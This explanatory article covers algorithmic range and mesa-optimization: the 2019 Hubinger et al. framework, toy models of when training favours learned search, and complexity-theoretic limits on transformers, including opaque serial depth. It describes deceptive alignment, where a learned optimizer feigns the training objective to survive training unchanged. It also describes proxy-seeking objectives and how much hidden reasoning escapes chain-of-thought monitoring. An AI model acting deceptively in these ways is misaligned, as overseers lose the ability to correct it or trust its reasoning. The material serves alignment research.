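# Algorithmic range and the emergence of mesa-optimization

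## What algorithmic range is

Algorithmic range is the breadth of algorithms that a training process can find in a given kind of machine-learning model. The term comes from research on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A model that can learn to run loops, keep intermediate results or search through possibilities has a wider range than one that can only store answers and read them back. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea and proposed that a wider range makes training more likely to produce a model that itself runs a search toward some objective. The proposal is relevant to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, because their design limits how many steps they can take in a row.

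### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Developers of machine-learning systems choose a neural network's architecture (its layout and the operations it can perform) and let a training process set its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), rather than writing the final program by hand. The training process is usually gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that improves the score on a training objective. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "base optimizer" for the training process and "learned algorithm" for the procedure the trained model carries out.

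"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the weights. A learned algorithm can also be an optimizer, in which case it is called a mesa-optimizer. The paper uses "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because the learned optimizer sits one level below the base optimizer that trained it. The term refers to the whole network running this type of algorithm, not to a smaller agent inside it. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well but runs no search, because the person who designed it had already done the searching.

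In their maze example, a model has to output a path from start to finish, and training uses only a single maze. One learned algorithm that does this perfectly is a stored list of turns. Another is a general path-finder, which extends candidate paths through whatever maze it receives until one of them reaches the exit. Only the path-finder is a mesa-optimizer, because it searches through paths for one that passes an internal test. Both algorithms give the same output on the training maze, but their lengths differ greatly. If the route passes 10,000 junctions with two ways forward at each, the list takes 10,000 bits, and a route twice as long takes twice as many, while the path-finder needs the same few dozen lines of code for any maze. A base optimizer that favours short programs might therefore arrive at the path-finder, even though training only required solving one maze.

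"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives two reasons to worry about unintended optimizers. A powerful search can lead a system to extreme actions far outside what its programmers had in mind. Training also shapes the objective of that search only indirectly. For example, a model that learned to reach doors in mazes where every door was red may really be searching for red things, and it may continue to find red things competently in mazes where the doors are blue.

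### The 2019 definition

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019) defines algorithmic range as the extent of the set of algorithms "capable of being found by the base optimizer", or, in a parenthetical gloss, "how expressive is the model space". It is the second in a sequence of forum posts also published as a paper. On its account, whether training produces a mesa-optimizer depends partly on the task and partly on the base optimizer, which here includes the architecture. The post argues that a wider algorithmic range makes it more likely that the base optimizer can find a mesa-optimizer, assuming it has an incentive to do so.

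Range is one of five features of the base optimizer that they discuss at length:

- Reachability is how hard it is for the base optimizer to arrive at a particular learned algorithm by small improvements.
- Inductive biases are tendencies of training to prefer some solutions, such as simple ones or fast ones, over others that fit the data equally well.
- Statefulness is the ability of the learned algorithm to save information and recall it later.
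- Hard-coded optimization is search that the designers build in themselves, such as the tree search in chess and Go programs, which leaves the learned algorithm less to gain from a search of its own.

These features overlap. The paper introduces range as a key factor in how reachable mesa-optimizers are, and it explains the effect of statefulness in terms of range.

### A change of name

The forum sequence *Risks from Learned Optimization*, dated 31 May 2019, uses the term "algorithmic range", but the paper dated 11 June puts the same paragraph under the heading "Model capacity". In the comments below *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a reader asked whether range differed from expressivity, the size of a model's hypothesis class (the set of input-output mappings it can represent), or inductive bias. An author replied that they cared more about "the different sorts of general procedures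 your model can learn to implement" than about the number of layers, but that range and model capacity were "basically the same thing". The author added that the paper now used the more familiar term to avoid needlessly confusing machine-learning researchers.

So the two names refer to a single factor, and a summary that lists both counts it twice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the research, keeps a web page for the paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*. The glossary on that page still has an entry under the older name, algorithmic range, but without the parenthesis about expressiveness. The glossary printed in the paper has no entry under either name.

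Besides changing the label, the paper moved a remark about model size from the post's discussion of inductive biases to the paragraph on model capacity, next to the claim that more capacity makes mesa-optimizers more likely. The remark is that a model's size limits how complex a function it can represent, so a base optimizer that is short of room has to get as much performance as it can from the space available, which favours compressed solutions. Since the paper describes a mesa-optimizer as a compressed solution, this implies that limited size makes mesa-optimizers more likely, which seems to contradict the claim about capacity. The two are consistent only if the claim about capacity concerns the variety of procedures and the remark about size concerns the amount of storage.

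### Storage, bias and reachability

By capacity, most machine-learning researchers mean storage, or how much a model can fit or remember. A commenter on the forum post distinguished storage from range with the example of a tabular learner, which is in effect a lookup table. Such a model has one entry for every possible input and learns each entry independently. With $N$ inputs and $K$ possible outputs, it can hold any of the $K^N$ possible mappings, so no model can fit more. But it runs only one procedure, which is to find the entry and return it. Hubinger and colleagues write that a tabular model will never be a mesa-optimizer. For example, a table with an entry for every maze up to some size would return the right path each time without searching for it.

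The lookup table shows that "expressive" has two senses. A model can be expressive in the mappings from input to output that it can represent, or in the procedures it can use to compute them. A lookup table has the most variety in mappings and the least in procedures. Only the variety of procedures matters for the argument, because a mesa-optimizer is defined by its internal structure. The two senses are easy to confuse. *Inner Alignment*, a draft textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives the 2019 definition alongside an explanation that ties range to the number of free parameters in the network. That explanation is roughly right within one architecture, because a larger network has room for longer procedures, but it fails across architectures, because a lookup table with billions of entries has billions of free parameters and still has little variety in its procedures.

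Range is the size of the set of algorithms a network can run, while inductive bias affects which of those algorithms training tends to find. Suppose a developer trains the same network twice, once with a penalty on large weights and once without. The network could run the same algorithms both times, but training may well settle on different ones. A comment in the same exchange put the paper's examples of wide range, recurrent networks and neural Turing machines, under inductive bias. This is partly right, because a choice of architecture usually affects both. A recurrent network makes loops possible, and because it reuses its weights at every step, it also biases training toward solutions that repeat the same operation.

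Reachability, unlike range, is a property of a single algorithm. Gradient descent is a local search, so it moves only to nearby settings of the weights, and mostly only when the score improves. To reach a path-finder, it needs a series of intermediate versions, each generally better than the last. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such a series may be hard to find, because a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it helps. For example, a path-finder solves no mazes unless it can both extend paths and recognise the exit. An algorithm can therefore be well within what an architecture allows even though all the algorithms near it perform poorly.

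### From a plain network to a search over programs

The lookup table has the narrowest algorithmic range. A plain feedforward network has a wider range because it can combine features of its input instead of only recognising the input as a whole. It passes the input once through a fixed stack of layers, which limits its serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computations in which each step needs the result of the one before. This limit is the same for easy and hard inputs. If each layer extends every candidate path through a maze by one cell, a 20-layer network can find an exit at most 20 cells away by this method, however wide the layers are.

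Extra width may even make search less necessary. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* suggested that a deep Q-network, which estimates how good each available action is, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. A commenter replied that with enough time and space such a network becomes a lookup table, and the authors added a footnote limiting their claim to reasonable computational constraints. Adding parameters to a feedforward network can therefore lead it to store answers as easily as to learn richer procedures.

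A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step and passes its activations, the intermediate numbers it has computed, to the next step. The path-finder can therefore continue for as long as the network runs, though it has to fit all its unfinished paths into a state of fixed size. Hubinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which recurrent networks learned optimization algorithms. A neural Turing machine adds an external memory that the network can write to and read from, where the path-finder can record which cells it has visited. Hubinger and colleagues name both designs as more likely than most to produce mesa-optimizers.

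"Risks from Learned Optimization" offers no way to measure algorithmic range, but feedforward networks, recurrent networks and neural Turing machines can be ranked without one. A recurrent network that runs for one step is a feedforward network, and a neural Turing machine with a recurrent core that doesn't use its external memory is a recurrent network. Each of the last two designs can therefore do everything the one before it can, and more.

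State accounts for most of the increase in range along this series. A feedforward network has to finish all its work before it produces its output, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes as an implicit penalty on slow algorithms. Search is slow compared with reading off a ready-made answer. A network that can save partial results avoids the penalty by continuing an unfinished search in the next step, so state increases range by giving the learned algorithm more time. The paper says that state increases "the model capacity", which makes sense only in the older meaning of capacity. Capacity can't mean storage here, because extra time adds no room to the weights. The paper, published in 2019, also discusses a network that keeps its state from one episode to the next and so goes on learning over the long term, but describes this architecture as completely hypothetical.

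A hypothetical base optimizer at the wide end searches all programs for the one with the shortest source code that solves the task. Its range is everything the programming language can express, including loops and memory. Hubinger and colleagues consider it more plausible here that the result will itself be an optimizer, and the maze shows why, since the path-finder is much shorter than the list. But this case doesn't isolate the effect of range, because two other features of the search could also produce an optimizer. It has the strongest possible bias toward short programs, and it doesn't have to get from one program to the next by small improvements.

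### Two meanings of "found"

For that imaginary program search, every algorithm that the language can express is one that the base optimizer can examine. Gradient descent offers no such guarantee, and so the phrase "capable of being found" has two meanings. Write $\Theta$ for all possible settings of an architecture's weights and $A(\theta)$ for the algorithm the model runs with weights $\theta$. The expressible set is

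$$E = \{A(\theta) : \theta \in \Theta\}.$$

The reachable set $R$ contains the members of $E$ that training has a reasonable probability of reaching, given its data, starting point and length. $R$ may be far smaller than $E$. Changing the training changes $R$ but not $E$, which depends only on the architecture.

The 2019 wording supports both readings. "How expressive is the model space" suggests $E$, and "found by the base optimizer" suggests $R$. If range means $R$, the statement that range helps to determine the reachability of mesa-optimizers is nearly a tautology. If it means $E$, the statement has content, but it only sets an upper limit. Training cannot find an algorithm that no setting of the weights produces, but this limit does not determine whether training will find one that some setting does produce.

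Different evidence is needed to place an algorithm in $E$ and in $R$. A researcher who works out by hand the weights that make a network run a path-finder has shown that the path-finder is in $E$, but has learned nothing about $R$. A training run that fails to produce a path-finder is weak evidence that it is not in $R$ and no evidence about $E$. Only two results settle both questions: a proof that no weights can implement the algorithm, which rules it out of both sets, and a trained network in which researchers can identify the search, which shows that it is in both.

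## Does a wider range make mesa-optimizers more likely?

The claim that a wider algorithmic range makes mesa-optimizers more likely takes up one sentence of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. Spelled out, the argument behind it has three premises:

1. A wider range is more likely to contain a mesa-optimizer.
2. The task rewards a model for being one.
3. Training can reach it by small improvements.

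If all three hold, widening the range makes training more likely to produce a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues support this with theory rather than experiments. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimizer, because researchers had no precise definition of "optimizer" and could see little of what happens inside a network.

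### What else a wider range contains

If one architecture can implement every algorithm that another can, it can implement at least as many mesa-optimizers. But the wider architecture can also implement more algorithms that solve the task without search. Suppose a narrow architecture can solve a task in 10 ways, 2 of which involve search, and a wider one can solve it in 1,000 ways, 20 of which involve search. The wider architecture has ten times as many mesa-optimizers, but a training process that selected a solution at random would find one 2% of the time instead of 20%. Real training doesn't select at random, so the likelihood of getting a mesa-optimizer depends on which solutions training tends to find.

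In the comments below the post, one commenter expected that a large enough network, trained for long enough, could play chess well using a very large number of heuristics, rules of thumb that lead from features of a position to a move without comparing alternatives. The commenter pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which combines a network with a hard-coded tree search, and expected the network to be very good even without the search. One of the post's authors put the network alone at about International Master level, which is strong but not superhuman, and suspected that it already did some searching internally and would have to do more to match the full program. The commenter suspected instead that if a network does run something like a tree search, a larger one trained in the same way might not.

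Another commenter replied with a game in which rules of thumb seem useless. Players start with an empty string of text. On each turn, a player adds A or B to the end, then replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 bits, and changing a single letter gives a result that looks unrelated. Player 1 wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. Players can't tell which letter is better by looking at the current string, so they have to compute where the moves lead.

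A model could still memorize this game from a fixed start, because it has only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences of moves. The commenter also suggested a one-player version with a random starting string, which has far too many starting points to store. In that version, a player who moves blindly wins about half the time. A player who works out ten complete sequences in advance and plays one that wins will lose only if all ten fail, which happens in about one in 1,024 games.

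The defender of heuristics accepted the example but limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, admitting they had not yet defined the term. When someone proposed machine learning as a realistic task that seems hard without search, the defender answered that people learn reasonably well without searching, depending on how loosely one uses "search". So the disagreement is now about how many real tasks resemble the hashing game. Chess only partly resembles it, since a good move often has visible signs, such as an undefended piece.

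The line between heuristics and search may also be less sharp than this exchange suggests. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who probably runs no elaborate tree search but relies on heuristics that often come from years of explicit search. The post predicts something similar in neural networks, a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities. Whether such a network contains a mesa-optimizer may have no yes-or-no answer, and a wider range could strengthen both the heuristics and the search-like abilities.

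### Variety of procedures and amount of storage

The suggestion that a larger chess network might stop searching is about the network's size, while the 2019 claim is about the kinds of procedure a model can run. The revised paper treats both as matters of model capacity, so it appears to say that more capacity makes mesa-optimizers both more and less likely.

The maze shows how both effects can be real. Suppose the route is so long that storing the list of turns takes 100,000 bits, while storing the path-finder takes 20,000. Which of these a model can learn then depends on its storage and on whether it can repeat a step as often as the maze requires.

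| | 50,000 bits of storage | 1,000,000 bits of storage |
|---|---|---|
| **Can repeat a step** | Only the path-finder fits | Both fit |
| **Cannot repeat a step** | Neither works | Only the list works |

The ability to repeat a step makes the path-finder possible, but extra storage lets a model store answers instead. A mesa-optimizer is therefore most likely in a model that can run a wide variety of procedures but has little storage. In practice, developers often change both together. Extra layers add both weights and serial depth, whereas extra width adds mostly storage. A difference in how much large and small networks search would therefore not be enough to settle the claim about range.

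When both algorithms fit, they score equally well on the training maze, so inductive bias determines which one training selects. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger expected this bias to favour search over heuristics because search is a relatively simple procedure that generalizes well.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes this. It says the simplicity argument is much weaker when every candidate program gets the same fixed amount of computation and training puts no strong pressure on length, conditions it attributes to gradient descent in modern deep learning. A program that searches has to evaluate several options before it returns the best, so a fixed budget leaves only a share for each. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had already hypothesized that penalizing length favours mesa-optimizers and penalizing running time disfavours them. They also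 conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. The simplicity argument is therefore strongest for the imaginary search over short programs, and much less certain for the networks that developers train.

### When the task rewards search

Some tasks offer nothing to a model that searches. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for instance. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to argue that diverse tasks are different. They measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking the best of 1,024 moves takes 10 bits. Training can apply this power in advance, by tuning the model's behaviour, or it can produce a model that applies the power itself while it runs. The toy model has four quantities:

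- $N$ is the number of different instances in the environment, each of which requires a completely distinct policy.
- $P$ is the total optimization power of the base optimizer, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the optimization power that the learned algorithm applies in each instance.
- $f(x)$ is the power that the base optimizer must spend to produce a learned algorithm capable of $x$ bits.

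After spending $f(x)$, the base optimizer has $P - f(x)$ bits left for tuning, and it has to spread them over all $N$ instances. The learned algorithm can direct all $x$ bits at the instance in front of it. If training settles on the value of $x$ that gives each instance the most optimization in total, that value is

$$x^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad P - f(x) \geq 0.$$

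The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Let $P = 1{,}000$ bits and $f(x) = 20x$, so that each bit of search uses 20 bits of training. In an environment with $N = 10$, each bit of search removes 2 bits of tuning from each instance and adds 1 bit of search, so the best $x$ is 0 and each instance gets 100 bits, all from tuning. With $N = 100$, each bit of search removes only 0.2 bits of tuning from each instance and still adds 1, so the best choice is to use all of $P$ for search. Then $x = 50$ and each instance gets 50 bits, compared with 10 bits from tuning alone.

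The paper notes that $x$ must have some maximum, because the learned algorithm has limited computing power. A low maximum can represent a narrow algorithmic range, although the paper doesn't use it this way. If the architecture allows at most $x = 5$, training uses 100 bits on search and 900 on tuning, and each of the 100 instances gets $9 + 5 = 14$ bits instead of 50. With only 10 instances ($N = 10$), the maximum has no effect because the best $x$ is already 0. In this model, a wider range leads to more search only if the task is diverse enough for search to help more than tuning.

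The model assumes that $f$ does not depend on $N$. The stated justification is that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. A commenter objected that this is true only of something like AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. Practical search methods rely on the structure of their problem. For example, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions is hard in general, but easy if no condition involves more than two variables. An efficient search therefore has to include knowledge of its environment, which takes additional training to learn.

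Hubinger replied that $f$ does vary between environments, but probably less than the amount of optimization they need, and the footnote now says only that $f$ is "relatively independent" of the environment. The commenter's intuition was strongly the opposite, and the model's result depends on who is right. If $f$ rises in proportion to diversity, say $f(x) = 0.2Nx$, the total becomes $P/N + 0.8x$. Search then adds $0.8x$ at every $N$, so diversity no longer favours it.

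Two other simplifications bias the model toward search. First, it assumes that each instance needs a distinct policy, so nothing learned about one instance helps with another. In chess, a rule about keeping the king safe helps in many positions, so tuning achieves more than $P/N$ suggests. Second, the model counts a bit of search as equal to a bit of tuning, but search works well only if a system can identify its options, predict their results and judge how good those results would be. AlphaZero had the exact rules of its games. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, did not use AlphaZero's approach, and one commenter took their success as a sign that training can do most of the optimizing in advance. The same commenter conceded that these networks might have contained mesa-optimizers that nobody could detect.

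### Reaching a search by small improvements

The toy model also assumes that training finds the best division of its budget. Gradient descent adjusts each weight to improve the score given the current values of all the others, so a new component helps only if it works with what is already there. In *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues infer that components with few dependencies tend to develop before those with many. A search has many dependencies because it needs parts to propose candidates, predict where each one leads, score the results and pick the winner. Like the half-built path-finder, it may bring no gain until all of these parts are in place.

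Suppose $P = 1{,}000$ and $N = 100$, as above, but the parts of a search do nothing until training has used 600 bits on them, and each bit of search after that takes another 20. Without search, each instance gets 10 bits. With a finished search, each gets 20, because the remaining 400 bits give $x = 20$. After training has used the 600 bits but before the search works, each gets only 4. A process that accepts only improvements therefore stays at 10, even though the architecture allows 20. Real training can cross some of these dips, and Hubinger and colleagues think its ability to escape them is likely to be critical.

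The dip is shallower if the parts of a search are useful for other reasons. A network that plays chess by heuristics already benefits from judging how good a position is, and a search can later use that judgement to score positions. Hubinger and colleagues describe another route, through predicting people. People often plan, so a model that predicts them probably has to represent planning, and it could reuse that machinery to plan for itself. They add that this could happen even when the task does not mention people, as long as people produced the training data.

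A wider range can also make mesa-optimizers more likely if it makes crude early versions of them useful. A recurrent network that has learned to compare the results of single moves can search further ahead by applying the same weights again. But the wider range may also make a good heuristic easier to find, and training may stop there.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, an AI safety researcher, nevertheless put the chance of a mesa-optimizer at about 70% if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, arrives within two decades through essentially current techniques. Shah reasoned that gradient descent is simple and inefficient, so any sophisticated learning would have to take place inside the trained model. The estimate assumes that training succeeds in producing such an AI, which already settles much of the question of reachability.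 It also concerns learning in general, so it applies to mesa-optimizers in the strict 2019 sense only if that learning works by search.

### Fewer mesa-optimizers, but more proxies

Keeping the range narrow could help developers avoid mesa-optimizers, but it also makes approximation errors more likely. A mesa-optimizer that cannot represent the training objective accurately can at best pursue an approximation of it. For this reason, evhub and colleagues call a large range possibly "both a blessing and a curse".

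Limited computation can have a similar effect. A mesa-optimizer that pursued the training objective directly would have to work out, each time it ran, how everything around it affects that objective. Training can avoid this computation by producing a mesa-optimizer that pursues a proxy, a simpler objective that usually correlates with the training objective. evhub and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for reproduction but gave them a direct concern for food, company and the avoidance of pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have no reason to avoid stubbing its toe until it worked out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

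In the comments below that post, Shah described this as a general pattern. Conditions that push training toward heuristics and proxies make mesa-optimizers rarer, but make any that do arise more likely to pursue a proxy. Shah listed algorithmic range among the factors that work this way, along with simplicity bias and penalties on running time.

The pattern doesn't settle whether a narrow range is safer overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of training runs on a narrow architecture produce a mesa-optimizer and 90% of those mesa-optimizers pursue a proxy. Then 9% of all runs produce a mesa-optimizer that pursues a proxy. On a wider architecture, 40% of runs might produce a mesa-optimizer. If half of those pursue a proxy, the overall share rises to 20%, but if only a fifth do, it falls to 8%.

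Hubinger agreed that Shah's pattern holds in general, but not always. Hard-coded optimization seems to help on both counts, and Hubinger suspected that a wider range eases some problems with proxies and possibly worsens others. A footnote to the post also leaves open how range affects deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer with a different objective works out which actions the training objective favours and takes them to get through training unchanged. This requires a fairly accurate representation of the training objective, which a wider range makes easier to learn.

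## Which algorithms a transformer can express

Hubinger and colleagues named recurrent networks and neural Turing machines as architectures with a wide algorithmic range. Whether a transformer belongs with them depends on whether one considers a single forward pass or a whole chain of thought. In a single forward pass, it has a fixed number of layers, like a plain feedforward network. When it writes a chain of thought and reads it back, it gains a loop and an external memory, the two features that give a neural Turing machine its wide range. In both cases, complexity theory can describe the set $E$ of algorithms the transformer can express without any information about training.

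### The limit on a single forward pass

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes all the tokens of its input in parallel. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token, and a small feedforward network then transforms the result. A longer input adds tokens but no layers, so parallel work grows with the input while serial depth hardly changes.

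In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal tied this limit to a class of problems called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of simple gates can solve it for every input length, with the number of gates growing only polynomially with the input length and the longest path through the circuit never exceeding some constant. The gates include threshold gates, which check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only TC0 problems in one forward pass, assuming that the precision of its numbers grows at most logarithmically with the input length.

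TC0 includes sorting and the multiplication of long numbers. Researchers believe that composing a long list of permutations lies outside it. Suppose someone shuffles five labelled cups many times, and the model has to work out the final order from the list of shuffles. Each shuffle acts on the arrangement left by the previous one, so the obvious method goes through the list one item at a time. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this task is as hard as any in NC1, a class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. If NC1 is larger than TC0, as most complexity theorists expect, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. With only four cups, the task is in TC0.

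Planning seems to be subject to a similar limit. In a Markov decision process, each action leads to new situations with known probabilities, and the planner looks for the actions with the highest expected reward. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve this problem in general. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind infer from this, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one forward pass.

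### Why a bounded search still fits

These results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they do not show that a transformer of a given size fails on inputs of a given size. For example, a faster way to track the cups is to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs. A list of 1,024 shuffles shrinks to 512, then 256, and after ten rounds one combined shuffle is left. If each round takes three layers, a 60-layer network can run 20 rounds, enough for $2^{20}$, or about a million, shuffles.

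The same is true of search. A network can compare many options at once, but it has to predict the consequences of each option one step at a time. In the hashing game, a wide enough network could follow all 1,024 sequences of moves in parallel. But each sequence contains ten hashes, and SHA-256 has 64 rounds that each depend on the last, so the straightforward method needs 640 rounds in a row. At three layers per round, a 60-layer network would not finish the first hash. A search over many options whose results take few steps to predict therefore fits into a forward pass much more easily than one that has to look far ahead.

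Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has asked experts in circuit complexity how much a limit on depth achieves. They agree so far that the limit has to be very low to achieve much, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post that quotes Irving. He calls a depth in the hundreds a "fake bound". The post also cites experiments on open-weight models in which models with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without a chain of thought. Its author is not very confident in the exact number because the experiments had several confounders.

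### What chain of thought adds

A language model produces one token per forward pass, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. In the cup task, it can write down the current order after every shuffle. Each forward pass then only has to apply one shuffle to an order already in the text, which takes a few layers no matter how many shuffles there are.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed how the gain depends on the number of written steps. If that number grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the input, an idealized transformer can track any system with a fixed number of states, including the five cups. If it can grow polynomially, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial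 time. Finding a route through a maze is in P. Trying every one of exponentially many plans takes more than a polynomial number of steps, although a cleverer method might solve the same task in polynomial time.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that circuits of $T$ gates can solve if it writes out $T$ steps. Intuitively, the model evaluates one gate at a time and writes down its value for later gates to use.

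A transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, if it has unlimited steps and calculates with unlimited precision. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved this in *Attention is Turing-Complete* (2021). Real models have finite precision and a maximum text length, so the theorem describes an idealization. Still, it shows that a model that writes out its work is limited by time and memory rather than by the kinds of procedure it can run.

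### What looping adds

A looped transformer gains serial depth by sending its activations through the same layers again, without writing intermediate tokens. Looping a fixed number of times only multiplies the depth by a constant, so the model stays within TC0. The complexity class changes if the number of loops can grow with the length of the input, even slowly. In the cup task, each loop can combine the shuffles in pairs, so a list twice as long needs only one more loop.

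Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a logarithmic number of loops is enough both to track any system with a fixed number of states and to decide whether two points in a network are connected. The second problem is equivalent to checking whether a maze has a route from start to finish. If the exit is 1,000 cells away, a search that extends its paths by one cell per layer needs 1,000 layers, while one that doubles the distance covered in every loop needs about ten loops. Doubling requires more parallel work, because the search has to keep track of routes between all pairs of cells. The proof gives the model $n^3$ blank tokens as working space for a network of $n$ points, or a billion tokens for a maze of 1,000 cells.

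A transformer can solve more problems by looping through its layers a logarithmic number of times than by writing the same number of tokens, partly because each loop passes on more information. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, whereas a loop passes on thousands of numbers for every token in the text.

Looping also separates the two kinds of capacity that the 2019 paper combined, serial depth and storage. Running 30 layers twice gives the same serial depth as 60 different layers, with half as many layer weights to store answers in. The looped model can express fewer functions than the 60-layer one because both passes must use the same weights. But it can run longer procedures than 30 layers run once, with no extra storage, and that combination favours a path-finder over a stored list of turns.

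### One forward pass or the whole run

The range of algorithms a transformer can express depends on whether "the learned algorithm" means one forward pass or the whole run, including the text it generates. For example, if a network has 60 layers and each step of a search, such as extending a path and checking the result, takes three layers, one forward pass can fit at most 20 steps in sequence.

| What one counts | Layers in sequence | Search steps in sequence |
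|---|---:|---:|
| One forward pass | 60 | 20 |
| One forward pass, stack looped twice | 120 | 40 |
| A run of 1,000 written tokens, no looping | 60,000 | up to 20,000 |

The last figure is a maximum because each forward pass can continue the search only from what it can recover from the text so far. A half-finished search may not fit into the few bits of one token, so the model may need many tokens to record it.

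In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues treated a recurrent network across all its time steps as one learned algorithm, and did the same for a neural Turing machine together with its memory. By the same standard, a transformer's learned algorithm covers its whole run, including its text. The text is a somewhat awkward memory because the model can add to it but not erase anything, though the model can always write an updated version later.

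Looking at single forward passes makes sense when studying pretraining, the first stage of training. Pretraining scores a model's prediction of each next token, so it mostly selects what happens within a pass. Later training on reasoning tasks usually scores the final answer, so it selects whole runs of many passes.

Whether a model counts as a mesa-optimizer can depend on whether we consider a single forward pass or the whole run. Suppose a model writes down five plans, scores each one and picks the best, while no single forward pass compares more than two numbers. The whole run is then a search toward an objective, even though no individual forward pass is.

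### Opaque serial depth

The number of layers is a crude measure of how much a model can do between writing one token and the next, because designers differ on what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a more exact measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret, such as a token in a chain of thought.

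Length here means circuit depth. A circuit may use operations on two numbers, such as addition or multiplication, and simple functions of one number. Its depth is the longest path from input to output. A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, where the circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the network's number of weights. Without this limit, a giant lookup table would give every function a shallow circuit.

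Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound. They take the network's own operations, break each one into operations on at most two numbers, and count along the longest path. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, for instance, because the circuit adds them in pairs. Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output:

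- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. The same procedure gives much larger numbers for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. Each model's name gives its approximate number of weights in billions.

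| Model | Upper bound at maximum text length | Added when the text doubles in length |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 20 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Longer texts add little depth, because attention sums over the tokens in pairs, so doubling the number of tokens adds only one round to each sum. These figures count elementary operations, most of which are small parts of a single matrix multiplication, so a depth of 11,662 represents far fewer than 11,662 steps of reasoning. The depth also depends heavily on what counts as one operation. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* notes that Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, put GPT-3's forward pass at about 400 serial operations, although GPT-3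 has 96 layers.

The measure also allows a comparison with the recurrent networks of the 2019 paper. For $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and activations of $D$ numbers each, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a transformer an opaque serial depth of order

$$L(\log T + \log D),$$

and a network that uses recurrent layers instead of attention one of order

$$(L + T)\log D.$$

Doubling the length of a long text nearly doubles the recurrent network's bound but barely changes the transformer's. Recurrent networks can therefore still have the wider range in hidden computation, as the 2019 ranking suggests. However, some recurrent designs lack this advantage. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that several popular models with a simplified, easily parallelized recurrence are also limited to TC0.

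Opaque serial depth depends on which steps count as interpretable. If people could no longer understand a model's chain of thought, its tokens would stop dividing the computation into short pieces, and the depth would rise steeply even if the network stayed the same. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tries to settle in advance what counts. It treats tokens as interpretable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating text or other media that people understand, even if later training has made them harder to read.

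Redwood Research also gives a rough formula for a standard transformer,

$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17).$$

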